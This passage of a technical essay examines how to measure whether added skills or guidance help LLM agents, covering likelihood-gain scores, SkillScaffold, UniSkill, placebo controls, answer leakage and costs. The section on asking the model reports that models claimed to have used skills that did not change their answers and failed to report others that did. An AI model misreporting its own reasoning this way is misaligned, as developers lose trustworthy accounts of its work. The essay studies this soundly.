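An experimenter could supply the reasoning from a known correct solution. By the end of it, however, the answer is usually almost certain with or without the guidance, so the gain is close to zero even if the guidance makes the model much more likely to find that reasoning. To measure the chance that the model reaches the answer on its own, we have to average over the reasoning it might write. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* gives this as

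$$\pi^{\text{CoT}}(a^* \mid q) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi(a^* \mid q, z)\big],$$

where $q$ is the problem, $a^*$ the correct answer, and $z$ a piece of reasoning that the model writes for this problem. For a log-likelihood gain, we need the logarithm of this average. Scoring the answer after a single piece of reasoning and taking the logarithm gives a result that is too low on average.

Suppose the model reasons well half the time and badly the other half, and the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 after good reasoning and 0.001 after bad reasoning. The answer's true probability is the average, 0.45, and the logarithm of that is −0.80. The average of the two logarithms is much lower, −3.51, because one of the probabilities is very small. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the average logarithm equals the logarithm of the true probability only if the reasoning makes no difference to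 the answer's probability.

The estimate improves if we average the probabilities over several pieces of reasoning before taking the logarithm. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses such averages in training because they bring the estimate closer to the true value. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs* shows how much this can matter. It trained Qwen 2.5 3B on short-answer mathematics problems with different rewards, then estimated the log-probability of the correct answers, divided by their length, from one and from 32 pieces of reasoning per problem:

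| What the training rewarded | One sample | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|
| A correct sampled answer | −3.55 | −2.38 |
| The probability of the correct answer | −2.73 | −1.68 |
| The average probability of its tokens | −0.85 | −0.59 |
| Its log-probability | −0.59 | −0.56 |

The error is large for some models and negligible for others, so it can change how models compare. The same model, trained to answer directly without reasoning, scored −0.76. The model in the third row looks worse than that with one sample and better with 32. Even the 32-sample estimates are too low on average.

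The error can also differ between two prompts. Suppose that without guidance, the answer has a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.001 the other half, and that guidance makes the reasoning more uniform, so that the probability is always 0.45. The chance of success stays at about 0.45, but the one-sample estimate rises on average from −3.51 to −0.80, an apparent gain of 2.71.

Averaging over reasoning requires the model to generate reasoning under both prompts, so scoring the answer no longer avoids rollouts. Scoring still reduces noise, because each piece of reasoning contributes a probability instead of a single right or wrong answer. There is little reason to take logarithms of these probabilities. The average probability with the guidance minus the average without it directly estimates the success gain, as long as the grader accepts only one way of writing the answer.

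## Do likelihood gains predict real improvement?

The log-likelihood gain does not determine the change in the success rate, so only experiments can show how closely the two are related. Two systems from October 2026 score skills on recorded attempts, and their developers ran new attempts to see whether higher-scoring skills helped more. A study from August 2026 similarly tested scores for single steps and found almost no relationship.

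### Scoring candidate skills on earlier attempts

*SkillScaffold* trains one model both to carry out tasks and to write skills. In the main version, the model reads its four unaided attempts at a task and their outcomes, then writes four candidate skills. One of them, for a household task in ALFWorld, contains instructions to find the soap bar, clean it in the sink and only then put it on the countertop.

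The system scores each candidate on the attempts it already has. The score is the average gain per token on the successes minus the average on the failures, divided by two, so a gain of 0.02 on the successes and −0.01 on the failures gives 0.015. Successes and failures have equal weight as groups, even if three of the four attempts succeeded.

The model then makes four more attempts. Its prompt includes the top-ranked candidate only if that candidate's score is positive. Training uses all eight attempts, and the score also serves as the reward for generating skills. The finished model works without any skills in its prompt.

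On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the system uses a simpler score, the gain on one successful attempt. If no attempt succeeded, it uses no skill.

### Success under four rules

*SkillScaffold* tested the score by applying four rules to the same tasks and candidates. The scores came from the recorded attempts, and the success rates came from separate attempts.

| Rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
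| Never use a skill | 61.8% |
| Use a random candidate | 60.1% |
| Always use the top-ranked candidate | 63.0% |
| Use the top-ranked candidate only if its score is positive | 67.6% |

Using a random candidate skill did slightly worse than using no skill. Always using the top-ranked candidate did 1.2 points better than using no skill, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came from sometimes using no skill.

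Let $f$ be the share of tasks on which the top-ranked candidate has a positive score. The last rule differs from using no skill only on these tasks, so to give its 5.8-point advantage, the skills must have raised performance there by $5.8/f$ points on average. It differs from always using a skill only on the remaining tasks, so to give its 4.6-point advantage, the skills must have lowered performance there by $4.6/(1-f)$ points on average. If $f$ were one half, the skills would have raised performance by 11.6 points on the tasks with a positive score and lowered it by 9.2 points on the rest.

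*SkillScaffold* also sorted all pairs of a task and a candidate into five groups by score. The average measured gain rose with the score.

### How much of this is about the skill?

The sign of the score may depend more on the task than on the skill. The model wrote the recorded attempts without a skill, and adding any text to the prompt tends to make them less probable. If $P$ is the distribution of attempts without the skill and $P_s$ the distribution with it, the average total gain over everything the model might write is

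$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P_s(\tau)}{P(\tau)}\right] = -D(P \,\|\, P_s) \le 0.$$

If all four attempts succeeded, the score is the average gain, which will tend to be negative for almost any skill. If all four failed, the score is the average gain with its sign reversed, so it will tend to be positive. The inequality does not strictly apply to gains per token, but they are likely to show the same tendency.

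The rule may therefore mostly amount to using a skill when the model has just failed without one. The training records fit this explanation. On ALFWorld, the system used a skill for nearly all tasks where all four attempts failed, some tasks with mixed results, and few tasks where all four attempts succeeded.

Such a rule could work even if the score contained no information about the individual skill, because skills help less when the baseline success rate is higher. *SkillScaffold* grouped tasks by how many of four extra attempts without a skill succeeded. The average candidate helped when only a minority of these attempts succeeded. When most or all succeeded, the average candidate did harm, and even the best one added little or nothing. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a model that always succeeds cannot improve.

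A useful fifth rule would pick a skill at random whenever most of the unaided attempts failed. If this rule also reached about 67%, the likelihoods would add very little. The rise across the five groups has the same weakness, because the groups with high scores probably contain many tasks with four failures.

Comparing a random candidate with the top-ranked one avoids this problem, since both rules use a skill on every task. The top-ranked candidate was 2.9 points better. This is the most direct evidence from the four rules that the score can distinguish between skills for the same task, but the advantage is small. The candidates may often have differed little in their effects. In a pilot with 100 tasks that left room for differences, only 28 had both a candidate that helped and one that harmed.

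During training on ALFWorld, success rose by 21.1 points between the unaided attempts and the later ones on tasks with four failures. It rose by 5.4 points on tasks with mixed results and fell by 2.3 points on tasks with four successes. Some of the 21.1-point gain would probably have appeared without a skill, because four failures can be bad luck. If the model has a 20% chance of solving a task without a skill, it will fail four times in a row 41% of the time, and it would still solve the task in 20% of later attempts without one.

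### What happens when training uses a worse score

*SkillScaffold* also trained models with parts of the method removed or altered. The table gives their success rates after training, with no skills in the prompt.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.8% | 45.1% |
| Random choice of skill | 79.9% | 39.2% |
| Scores shuffled among the candidates | 82.8% | 37.1% |
| Top-ranked skill always used | 85.8% | 39.6% |
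| No training in writing skills | 89.6% | 39.5% |
| No training in writing skills, and random choice | 81.3% | 40.3% |
| Training in writing skills, but skills never used | 90.3% | 41.5% |

These results are indirect evidence. They show that a model learns more when it practices with skills selected by their scores, but not how closely a score matches a skill's success gain. Shuffling the scores presumably also disrupts the training in how to write skills, so the 12-point drop on ALFWorld may have two causes.

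Comparing the two versions without that training better isolates the effect of how the skill is chosen. Choosing by score instead of at random raised performance by 8.3 points on ALFWorld but lowered it by 0.8 points on WebShop. This may be because the WebShop score relies on a single successful attempt, though the benchmarks differ in many other ways.

### Comparing a success with a failure

*UNISKILL* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores a new skill only on tasks where the model has both succeeded and failed. The system retrieves one stored skill for a task and makes eight attempts with it. The model then compares a successful attempt with a failed one and can add a new skill, revise the retrieved skill or change nothing. If it adds or revises a skill, the system scores the new text on another success, $\tau^+$, and another failure, $\tau^-$. The model did not see these two attempts when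 it wrote the text, so it is harder to earn a high score by copying details from them.

Let $J(\tau; s)$ be the average log-probability per token of the recorded actions with skill $s$ in the prompt, calculated for each step and then averaged over the steps. For a retrieved skill $s$ and a new skill $s'$, the score is

$$R = \underbrace{\big[J(\tau^+; s') - J(\tau^+; s)\big]}_{\Delta^+} - \underbrace{\big[J(\tau^-; s') - J(\tau^-; s)\big]}_{\Delta^-}.$$

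The model wrote both attempts with the retrieved skill in its prompt, so a new skill tends to make both less probable. Subtracting $\Delta^-$ removes the part of this drop that the two attempts share. *SkillScaffold*'s score also removes the shared part on tasks with mixed results, but not on tasks where every attempt had the same outcome.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect a contrast of this kind to track success. Let $p$ be the chance of success with the retrieved skill and $p'$ the chance with the new one. We can split the total gain into a success ratio and a divergence, as before, but now for failures as well. Subtracting the average over failures from the average over successes gives

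$$\text{contrast} = \log\frac{p'}{1-p'} - \log\frac{p}{1-p} - D_S + D_F.$$

$D_S$ and $D_F$ measure how much the new skill changes the mix of successful attempts and the mix of failed attempts. If the two are equal, the contrast is exactly the change in the log-odds of success. For example, a rise in the success rate from 40% to 60% would give 0.81. UniSkill's score follows this formula only loosely, because it uses one successful and one failed attempt and averages over tokens and steps.

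The score can be positive even if the new skill makes the successful attempt less probable, as long as it reduces the probability of the failed attempt even more. UniSkill therefore stores a skill only if both $R$ and $\Delta^+$ are positive. A separate language model must also approve the edit.

A positive score means that the new skill looks better than the retrieved one, but it may still be worse than no skill. Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time without a skill, 40% with the retrieved skill and 50% with the new one. The new skill beats the retrieved one by 10 points, but a developer would do better to use neither. When the system has retrieved nothing, the score compares the new skill with no skill.

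### Thirty-two attempts with each skill

Lu and colleagues tested the score on ALFWorld at two points in training. Each time, they froze the model and randomly sampled 100 new skills that the separate language model had approved. They ran each skill's original task 32 times with the new skill and 32 times with the retrieved one, or with no skill if the system had retrieved none.

| | Training step 25 | Training step 75 |
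|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between score and measured gain | 0.312 | 0.367 |
| Skills with a positive score | 53 | 64 |
| Mean gain of skills with a positive score | +8.4 points | +7.2 points |
| Mean gain of skills with a negative score | −3.4 points | −0.5 points |
| Positively scored skills that lowered measured success | 13 (24.5%) | 10 (15.6%) |

With 100 skills, the 95% intervals run from about 0.1 to 0.5 for the first correlation and from about 0.2 to 0.5 for the second. The relationship is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the increase from the first correlation to the second may be. The mean gain across all skills was about 3 points at step 25 and 4 points at step 75, so keeping only the skills with a positive score raised the mean considerably.

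The measured gains are noisy too. With 32 attempts in each condition, the standard error of a gain can reach 12.5 points. Some of the apparent harm may not be real, and some harmful skills may have looked helpful. Such noise usually weakens a correlation, so the scores probably correlate with the true gains somewhat more strongly than the table shows.

The test excludes tasks that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, because UniSkill needs at least two successes and two failures among eight attempts at a task to write and score a skill. The results therefore cannot come from the contrast between all-success and all-failure tasks that complicates *SkillScaffold*'s results. But the test compares skills written for different tasks, so it does not directly show how well the score ranks several skills for the same task.

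Lu and colleagues also removed the score from the reward for writing skills, while still using it to decide which skills to store. Success on ALFWorld fell from 98.4% to 89.1% with skill retrieval and from 96.1% to 84.4% without it. A version with no training in skill writing reached 87.5% with retrieval, so training skill writing without the score brought little benefit. A score that is often wrong for individual skills can still be a good training reward, because its errors partly cancel out over many skills.

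### When a good score goes with a worse result

In some cases, the score correctly predicted whether successes would rise or fall, for an obvious reason. For the task of finding a bowl and putting it on the fridge, the retrieved skill suggested looking in cabinets, and the new skill added that the agent should open the closed ones. The new skill scored +0.022, and successes rose from 7 to 21 out of 32. Another skill, for placing two newspapers in an armchair, scored −0.017, and successes fell from 17 to 4.

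Lu and colleagues also examined three skills that had positive scores but made the model do worse.

| Task | $\Delta^+$ | $\Delta^-$ | Score | Successes out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a kettle and put it on a stove burner | −0.0045 | −0.0152 | +0.0107 | 15 → 8 |
| Put two kettles in one cabinet | +0.0009 | −0.0268 | +0.0277 | 30 → 24 |
| Put two remote controls in an armchair | +0.0028 | −0.0103 | +0.0131 | 16 → 6 |

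The skill for cleaning a kettle added more places to search. The agent wasted steps on them, since the kettle was in a cabinet, which the retrieved skill already listed. UniSkill would not have stored this skill because its $\Delta^+$ was negative. The same test on $\Delta^+$ excluded 4 of the 13 positively scored skills that lowered success at step 25, but the other 9 passed.

In the task with two kettles, the new skill gave a sensible procedure for handling several objects. Without the skill, the agent usually put one kettle away and went straight back for the other, but with it the agent sometimes kept searching after it had seen both kettles, or put them in different cabinets.

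The skill for the remote controls told the agent to keep searching until it had found all the objects, but didn't tell it to put down the first before looking for the second. An agent in ALFWorld can carry only one object at a time. In several attempts, the agent reached the armchair with one remote control and then left to search for the other, still carrying the first.

Scoring recorded attempts can easily miss such mistakes, because even if a skill makes a wrong action more likely, the next step is still scored after the recorded actions. In a fresh attempt, the agent has to continue from its own mistake.

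### Scores for single steps

In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) asked whether likelihoods can identify the steps in an attempt that affected its outcome. In the original August version, Zhang concluded that none of the signals tested could do this better than chance, but weakened this conclusion in a later revision.

The experiment used 50 ALFWorld attempts by Qwen2.5-7B. For each step, Zhang restored the game to its state just before the agent's action. The model then continued the task three times after the original action and three times after each of four alternatives. A step's contribution is the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the alternatives.

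One of the signals was an outcome-conditioned score. Zhang added the attempt's outcome and final observation to the prompt, then measured how probable the recorded action was compared with the other actions in the same attempt. The rationale is that an action probably contributed to a success if it becomes likely when the prompt includes that outcome. The median rank correlation between this score and the measured contribution was 0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.109 to 0.081. Ratings by a larger language model had a slightly higher correlation, 0.114.

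The outcome-conditioned score does not subtract a baseline, the action's probability without the outcome, so predictable actions score highly whether or not they matter. Zhang found a median rank correlation of 0.86 between the score and the ordinary log-probability of the action. This resembles confounding by difficulty, but the difference left after subtracting the baseline had no detectable correlation with the contribution either.

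*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) gives a possible reason. Let $q_1$ be the probability of an action $v$ in state $s$ among attempts that succeed, and $q_0$ its probability among attempts that fail. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{q_1(v \mid s)}{q_0(v \mid s)} = \log\frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, v)}{P(\text{failure} \mid s, v)} - \log\frac{P(\text{success} \mid s)}{P(\text{failure} \mid s)}.$$

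The ratio therefore shows how much the action changes the log-odds of success, if nothing unmeasured influences both the action and the outcome. But $q_1$ and $q_0$ must describe attempts that really succeeded or failed. A model told that an attempt succeeded may not give the attempt's actions the probabilities they have among real successes.

*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) scored the same tokens under two prompts written to have opposite effects. The changes in probability mostly went in the same direction under both, which suggests that they measured how sensitive a token was to the added text rather than how much it contributed to the answer.

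The measured contributions in Zhang's experiment were also unreliable. For the revised version, Zhang ran 27,520 new continuations at 172 steps, in two independent sets with 16 continuations per action. The two sets agreed fairly well on the sizes of the contributions, with a linear correlation of 0.736, but their rank correlation was only 0.330. The original measurements, which used three continuations per action, had a rank correlation of 0.063 with one of the new sets. Even an accurate score might have matched such measurements poorly, and Zhang now stresses that the result does not show that the score is uninformative.

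A more practical test showed no clear benefit either. Zhang used the score to choose where to try a different action in 30 failed attempts. Removing the outcome from the prompt changed the chosen step in 7 of the attempts, but the average success rate stayed the same. In a later test with fresh continuations and more steps to choose from, the version with the outcome did 0.8 points worse (interval −5.0 to +3.1).

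### Why the results are compatible

The three studies hold different things fixed and try to predict different outcomes:

| | Text added or changed in the prompt | What the score should predict |
|---|---|---|
| *SkillScaffold* | A skill, compared with none | The skill's effect on success at the task |
| Lu and colleagues | A new skill, compared with the retrieved one | The new skill's effect on success at the task |
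| Zhang | The outcome of the attempt | One action's effect on success |

Likelihoods can be informative about a whole skill but nearly useless for locating the important steps. The score for a skill combines changes over all the steps of an attempt, so some errors at single steps can cancel out, while the score for a step covers only the few tokens of one command. The skill score also uses the outcomes to sort real attempts into successes and failures, and does not depend on how the model reacts to being told an outcome.

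Zhang's results are a reason to be cautious about interpreting the details of a skill's gain. If a skill raises the probability of a particular action, that action is not necessarily where the skill helps.

### What a correlation of about 0.35 allows

Suppose that scores and true gains are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.35, close to what Lu and colleagues found. If we pick two skills at random, the one with the higher score has the larger true gain 61% of the time. Among the top-scoring 10% of skills, about 74% are better than the median skill. For a developer with hundreds of candidates, the score is a worthwhile filter.

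The score is much less informative about a single skill. Knowing it reduces the standard deviation of our estimate of the gain by only 6%. Even a skill with a score two standard deviations above average has a 23% chance of being worse than average. In the measurements, about one in six to one in four skills with positive scores lowered the success rate. A positive score is therefore a good reason to test a skill, but confirming that the skill helps takes paired runs, probably more than 32 per condition if the gain is only a few points.

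Correlations of this size may also reflect the strength of an effect more than its direction. *Before the Next Rollout* (2026) tried to predict how a skill's usefulness changes when training updates the model, and measured the real changes with repeated paired continuations. A signal based only on the size of the shift in behavior correlated at 0.395 with the size of the change in usefulness. But signals that also used rewards were better at finding the skills that had become less useful, which a developer would want to remove.

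It is also unclear how far these figures apply to other forms of the gain. Lu and colleagues measured their correlations on household tasks, using a gain that contrasts successes with failures. ARISE computes its information gain only from correct solutions, which are long mathematical texts. In such texts, changes in wording can more easily outweigh changes in the chance of success.

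## Controls for extra length, leaked answers and wording

If two prompts differ only in added guidance, that guidance causes the difference in results. It can teach the model a method, but it also makes the prompt longer, may reveal the answer, and may share phrases with the solution being scored. We need further comparisons to find out whether the method itself would help on new problems.

### Placebo texts

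In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test a library of the same name, which contains 216,938 skills drawn from research papers, technical websites and public code repositories. They gave four models programming and data-processing tasks that a script could grade. Each model attempted each task without skills, with the three skills whose titles best matched the task's keywords, and with a placebo of three irrelevant skills of matched length, the same three every time. The last two columns show how many tasks each model gained minus how many it lost, compared with using no skills.

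| Model | Tasks | Success without skills | Net change, retrieved skills | Net change, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 454 | 96% | +1 | +1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,979 | 87% | −77 | −57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 499 | 93% | −9 | −7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 500 | 93% | −4 | 0 |

The retrieved skills never beat the placebo of irrelevant skills. Claude Haiku lost 77 tasks with the retrieved skills and 57 with the irrelevant ones, so most of the loss probably comes from having three extra documents in the prompt. Without the last column, a developer might blame the loss on bad advice in the skills.

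Sha and colleagues attribute these effects to the extra tokens. The placebo can't quite establish that, because irrelevant instructions may distract a model more than neutral text of the same length. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also warns that replacing everything before a problem does not separate the effect of length from that of the problem's position.

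A placebo can also make a text look better than it is. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, gave models a partial solution containing an error and measured how often they recovered and solved the problem. Qwen3-4B succeeded in 66.0% of attempts with no further help, 88.5% with a worked solution to the problem, and 51.0% with a placebo, which was a worked solution to a different problem. The solution to the problem added 22.5 points compared with no text, which is what a developer would gain by adding it. It added 37.5 points compared with the placebo, because the placebo itself lowered the success rate by 15 points.

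Sha and colleagues also tested tasks that required one particular skill. The first test used tasks that depended on invented rules, such as an arbitrary checksum, that appeared only in the skill. All four models scored 0% without it and between 72% and 100% with it. In the second test, 18 tasks required details from research papers, such as doses and sample sizes, and the right skill from the library raised success from 0% to between 61% and 78%. The placebo scored 0% in both tests, so length cannot explain the improvement. Keyword retrieval also scored 0% in the second test, even though the library contained the right skills, because it searched only titles and returned unrelated skills.

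These results show that models can read a skill and apply it. In the second test, however, the models had to repeat values printed in the skill. That is a fair test of looking up facts, but a test of mathematical reasoning would be invalid if the skill contained the answer.

### The same filler in both prompts

In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked a model questions about web pages that an agent had visited earlier. Each memory was the record of one page visit. Both prompts contained the same four unrelated page visits as filler, and one also contained the memory. The model therefore had to find the memory among other material, as it would in real use.

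The prompts still differ in length despite the filler, because the memory is added on top of it and a typical page visit has about 7,000 tokens. Yang, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiment had no placebo of matched length. Instead, they compared each memory's effect on questions whose answer it contained with its effect on similar questions whose answer it did not contain. The gain was 33 points larger when the memory contained the answer (95% interval 21 to 46). The same memories appear on both sides of this comparison, so the effect of their length largely cancels out.

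A later experiment made the prompts equally long by adding more filler to the one without the memory. The full page visits still raised accuracy by 35 points on questions whose answer they contained. Summaries of the same visits, padded to the same total length, raised it by only 4 points. The summaries had often dropped the answer because the model wrote them without seeing the questions.

A single changed answer is weak evidence that the guidance helped or harmed. When Yang, Yan and colleagues paired memories with random questions, adding the memory corrected 11.8% of the wrong answers and made 14.5% of the right ones wrong. Moving a memory to another place in the prompt changed whether it seemed to help, harm or do nothing in 10% of cases. Repeating 1,124 identical requests a day later changed 82 of the results. An experimenter should therefore run both conditions in the same session and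 vary the text's position across tasks.

### Skills made from the test problems

A placebo cannot detect a leaked answer, because a text that contains the answer will easily outperform an irrelevant one. Qiu and Agarwal also tested problems that a model had failed in all 12 attempts. In new attempts, Qwen3-8B solved 0% of them unaided, 1.4% when given the solution to a different problem, and 58.6% when given the correct solution. Across three model sizes, a third of the improved answers closely reproduced the supplied solution, and only 45.7% were complete, self-contained derivations.

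Leaks are harder to notice when the guidance looks like a general skill. In *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a model to condense each attempt at a problem into a short skill card, with advice on when to use a method, what to do, what to avoid and what to check. The system files each card under the original question plus 10 to 20 keywords. If the cards are later tested on that same question, a keyword search will almost certainly find the card made from it.

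Zhao and colleagues avoided this by making cards from 93,000 mathematics problems and testing them on 10,000 others. The cards raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 59.6% to 61.4%.

*Scaffolding, Not Stronger Reasoning*, a paired study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested published cards of this type and found gains of 10.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, 4.2 for GPT-5.4 and 0.6 for GPT-5.5. The gains disappeared when the experimenters removed the cards made from the exact test problems, and GPT-5.5 then scored 2.6 points lower than with no card.

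The drop does not prove that the cards contained answers, because some of it may come from the model having a less suitable card once the problem's own card is removed. But a new problem has no card of its own, so a developer should expect results like those after the removal. The study's manual checks suggest why cards from other problems can harm a strong model. Many failures came from advice that only partly applied and led the model to adopt a different convention or consider the wrong limiting case.

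### Scoring the solution a skill came from

Leakage distorts likelihood gains even more than success rates. Suppose the writer of a skill copies a 20-token sentence from a solution, and an experimenter then scores that solution. If the copy raises the probability of each of these tokens from 0.5 to 0.95, the gain is

$$20 \times \ln\frac{0.95}{0.5} \approx 12.8.$$

A skill that raises the probability of the decisive step from 0.2 to 0.6 adds only 1.1 nats to the log-likelihood. The copied sentence adds almost twelve times as much, even if many other wordings would have been just as correct. In a paired run, the grader checks only the final answer, so copying phrasing doesn't raise the score by itself, although copying an answer still does.

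A "skill" that consisted of the whole solution would give the highest possible gain. For a 2,850-token solution with a probability near $10^{-130}$, the gain could approach 300, far more than any general method could achieve. ARISE's formula for the gain does not rule out scoring the solutions its skills came from.

Testing on solutions that the skill's writer has not seen prevents this direct copying. UniSkill does this, but its held-out attempts are at the same task. Two solutions to the same mathematics problem have the same final answer and often the same intermediate results, so a skill that includes "the answer is 2" would still score well. If the skill should work on new problems, the experimenter needs to test it on problems the writer has not seen, even in reworded form.

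### Hints about style

A skill can change the probability of a solution by changing the expected style, even on a held-out problem. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *OpenClaw-RL* with hints that contained no mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B wrote one answer to each of 32 mathematics problems. The hint for answers of up to 466 tokens was that the response was too brief and should give more detail, while the hint for longer answers was to be more succinct. The researchers then scored the existing answers with and without the hint.

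Some tokens showed extreme changes in log-probability. Wang, Chen and colleagues caution that these are changes in the likelihood of a fixed answer and do not measure the quality of a new one. A request for brevity can make a long, correct solution much less probable without making the model any less likely to solve the problem. The exact sizes of the changes deserve little weight because the description does not make clear whether the same model scored the answers with and without the hint. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored them with the hint. If the smaller model scored them without it, the changes also include differences between the two models.

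Guidance with real mathematical content has the same side effect. In *RLCSD*, Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) put a correct solution in the prompt and scored the model's own attempts with and without it. The average absolute change in log-probability was 0.263 for style tokens, such as "Wait", "Therefore" and line breaks, and 0.083 for numbers and mathematical symbols. *Calibrating Teacher--Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the probabilities of largely the same tokens tended to change whatever text was added, while those of numbers and symbols stayed comparatively stable. For the 24 word forms most prone to change, the average change was 0.080 with an added instruction and 0.436 with a full solution.

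To reduce the effect of style, Pan and colleagues also score each attempt with a wrong solution in the prompt. They present it in exactly the same format and even label its answer as correct. They then subtract one change from the other. For a token $y$ in an attempt at problem $q$, with correct solution $c$ and wrong solution $w$, this gives

$$\big[\log P(y \mid q, c) - \log P(y \mid q)\big] - \big[\log P(y \mid q, w) - \log P(y \mid q)\big] = \log \frac{P(y \mid q, c)}{P(y \mid q, w)},$$

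where the tokens before $y$ are the same throughout. Any change in style that both solutions cause drops out. Tokens with large remaining differences more often had mathematical content, and adding this contrast improved existing training methods that used the uncorrected change.

The probability without any solution cancels too, so the difference does not show whether the correct solution is better than no text. The control also depends on how closely the two texts match. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* notes that even when a pair is intended to differ only in one mathematical claim, the contrast can reflect wording and formatting.

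Qiu and Agarwal tested how useful the uncorrected change is for choosing between continuations of a solution. Just before a known error, the model wrote four 128-token continuations. Qiu and Agarwal then picked either the one with the highest average log-probability or the one whose average log-probability rose most when the prompt included a worked solution. The second method raised later success from 57.4% to 63.1% for the smallest model, but made no reliable difference for the two larger ones (73.7% to 74.3%, and 80.5% to 79.3%).

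### Rewording, renaming and replacing a skill

An experimenter who measures success rates can test the role of wording directly by rewriting the skill. Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models this way on 300 true-or-false logic problems in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*. The correct skill described how to apply rules step by step in the permitted direction. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, for the two models that benefited most.

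| Text in the prompt | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct skill | +49 | +52 |
| Correct skill, reworded | +47 | +56 |
| Correct skill under another skill's name | +43 | +50 |
| Another skill's procedure under the correct name | +7 | −1 |
| Irrelevant skill | +2 | 0 |

For these two models, the benefit remained when the wording or name changed but mostly disappeared when the procedure changed, so the procedure itself mattered. Of the other ten models, only Qwen2.5-14B gained more than 5 points from the correct skill.

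### Why asking the model is not enough

Asking a model whether it used the skill is simple, but its reply can be a poor guide to whether the skill changed its answer. Hu and colleagues asked after each answer, so that the question could not influence it. On the logic problems, every model claimed to have used the correct skill at least 97% of the time, but removing the skill changed between 1% and 56% of the answers, depending on the model.

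The mismatch was clearest on 200 easier logic problems. Eight models answered all of them correctly with and without the skill, yet still claimed to have used it. The models may have followed the skill's procedure to answers they would have reached anyway, so the unchanged answers don't prove that they ignored it. But a developer can't tell from the claim whether the skill is worth keeping.

Models can also fail to report an influence. Qwen2.5-14B never reported using the irrelevant skill, but removing that skill changed 31% of its answers. Removing the correct skill changed a similar share, 29%, but the correct skill raised accuracy by 17 points and the irrelevant one by only 1. Measuring whether a skill helps therefore requires checking whether the changed answers became right or wrong, not just counting them.

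Having another language model read the reasoning did not help identify the runs in which the skill changed the answer. This judge, which saw only attempts made with the skill, decided that the skill had affected the answer in 76% of runs. Removing the skill changed the answer in 31% of those runs, compared with 34% of all runs.

### A design that combines the controls

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the skill "exponential_base_matching" helps a model solve new equations. One design would be:

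1. Divide the problems into a source set and a test set, with no reworded versions of the same problem in both. Write the skill from the source set only.
2. For each test problem, choose a placebo: a skill on an unrelated topic with the same format and length. Vary the placebo between problems so that one unusually distracting text does not decide the result.
3. Write a paraphrase of the skill that keeps its method and length.
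4. Run every test problem with no added text, with the placebo, with the skill and with the paraphrase. Use the same settings and session, and put the added text in the same place each time.
5. Collect correct solutions from the attempts with the placebo, and score them with the placebo, the skill and the paraphrase in the prompt.

The solutions come from placebo attempts, so the lower bound on the success ratio applies with the placebo as the baseline. If the average total gain over the placebo is positive on a problem, and there are enough solutions to estimate it well, the model is more likely to solve that problem with the skill than with the placebo.

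Here are invented results for 800 test problems:

| Prompt | Success rate | Average log-likelihood gain over the placebo |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | 60% | not scored |
| Placebo | 57% | 0 |
| Skill | 66% | +2.0 |
| Paraphrase | 65% | +0.5 |

The skill adds 6 points compared with no text. This is its 9-point advantage over the placebo minus the 3 points lost by adding the placebo. The developer needs the 6-point figure to decide whether to use the skill as it stands, because including the skill always makes the prompt longer. Since the skill beats the placebo by 9 points, a shorter version might do even better.

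If the skill corrected 88 wrong answers and made 40 right ones wrong, the 6-point gain would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. Chance could easily explain the 1-point difference between the skill and its paraphrase. But the likelihood gain falls by three quarters with the paraphrase, so most of it depended on the original wording. A developer who ranks skills by likelihood could average the gain over several paraphrases of each skill.

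The developer can then repeat the runs on the source problems to check for leaked answers. If the skill adds 18 points there but only 6 on the test problems, it probably contains details of the source problems, and 6 points is the better estimate for new equations.

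## What the measures cost and what the shortcuts lose

Testing one skill with all of these controls means attempting every problem four times, or 3,200 attempts for 800 problems. Few developers can do that for every skill in a large library, so they also need to know how much computation the shortcuts take and what they miss.

### Counting rollouts and scorings

Suppose a developer has $M$ candidate skills for a task. Paired runs take $K$ rollouts with each skill and $K$ without any. The rollouts without a skill can serve as the baseline for every candidate, so the total is $(M+1)K$. To compute log-likelihood gains on $N$ stored solutions, the developer scores each solution once with each skill and once without any, which takes $MN + N$ forward passes.

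| Measure | Extra work | With M = 4, K = 8 and N = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Running utility | One small calculation per use | No rollouts or scorings |
| Log-likelihood gain | MN + N scorings | 20 scorings |
| Paired runs | (M + 1)K rollouts | 40 rollouts |

Each additional candidate requires eight more rollouts with paired runs, but only four more scorings with the likelihood method. Updating a running utility takes almost no time. Li and colleagues report that maintaining ARISE's skill library, including the utility updates, takes 0.1 seconds of a 59.7-second training step.

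The figure of 20 scorings excludes the work of generating the solutions. *SkillScaffold* takes them from unaided attempts that are needed for training anyway. A developer without existing solutions would have to generate them, and on a hard task, getting four correct ones may take many attempts.

### Why scoring costs less than generating

A model generates a solution one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. A solution of 2,850 tokens therefore takes about 2,850 forward passes. When the solution already exists, the model can process all of its tokens in a single forward pass.

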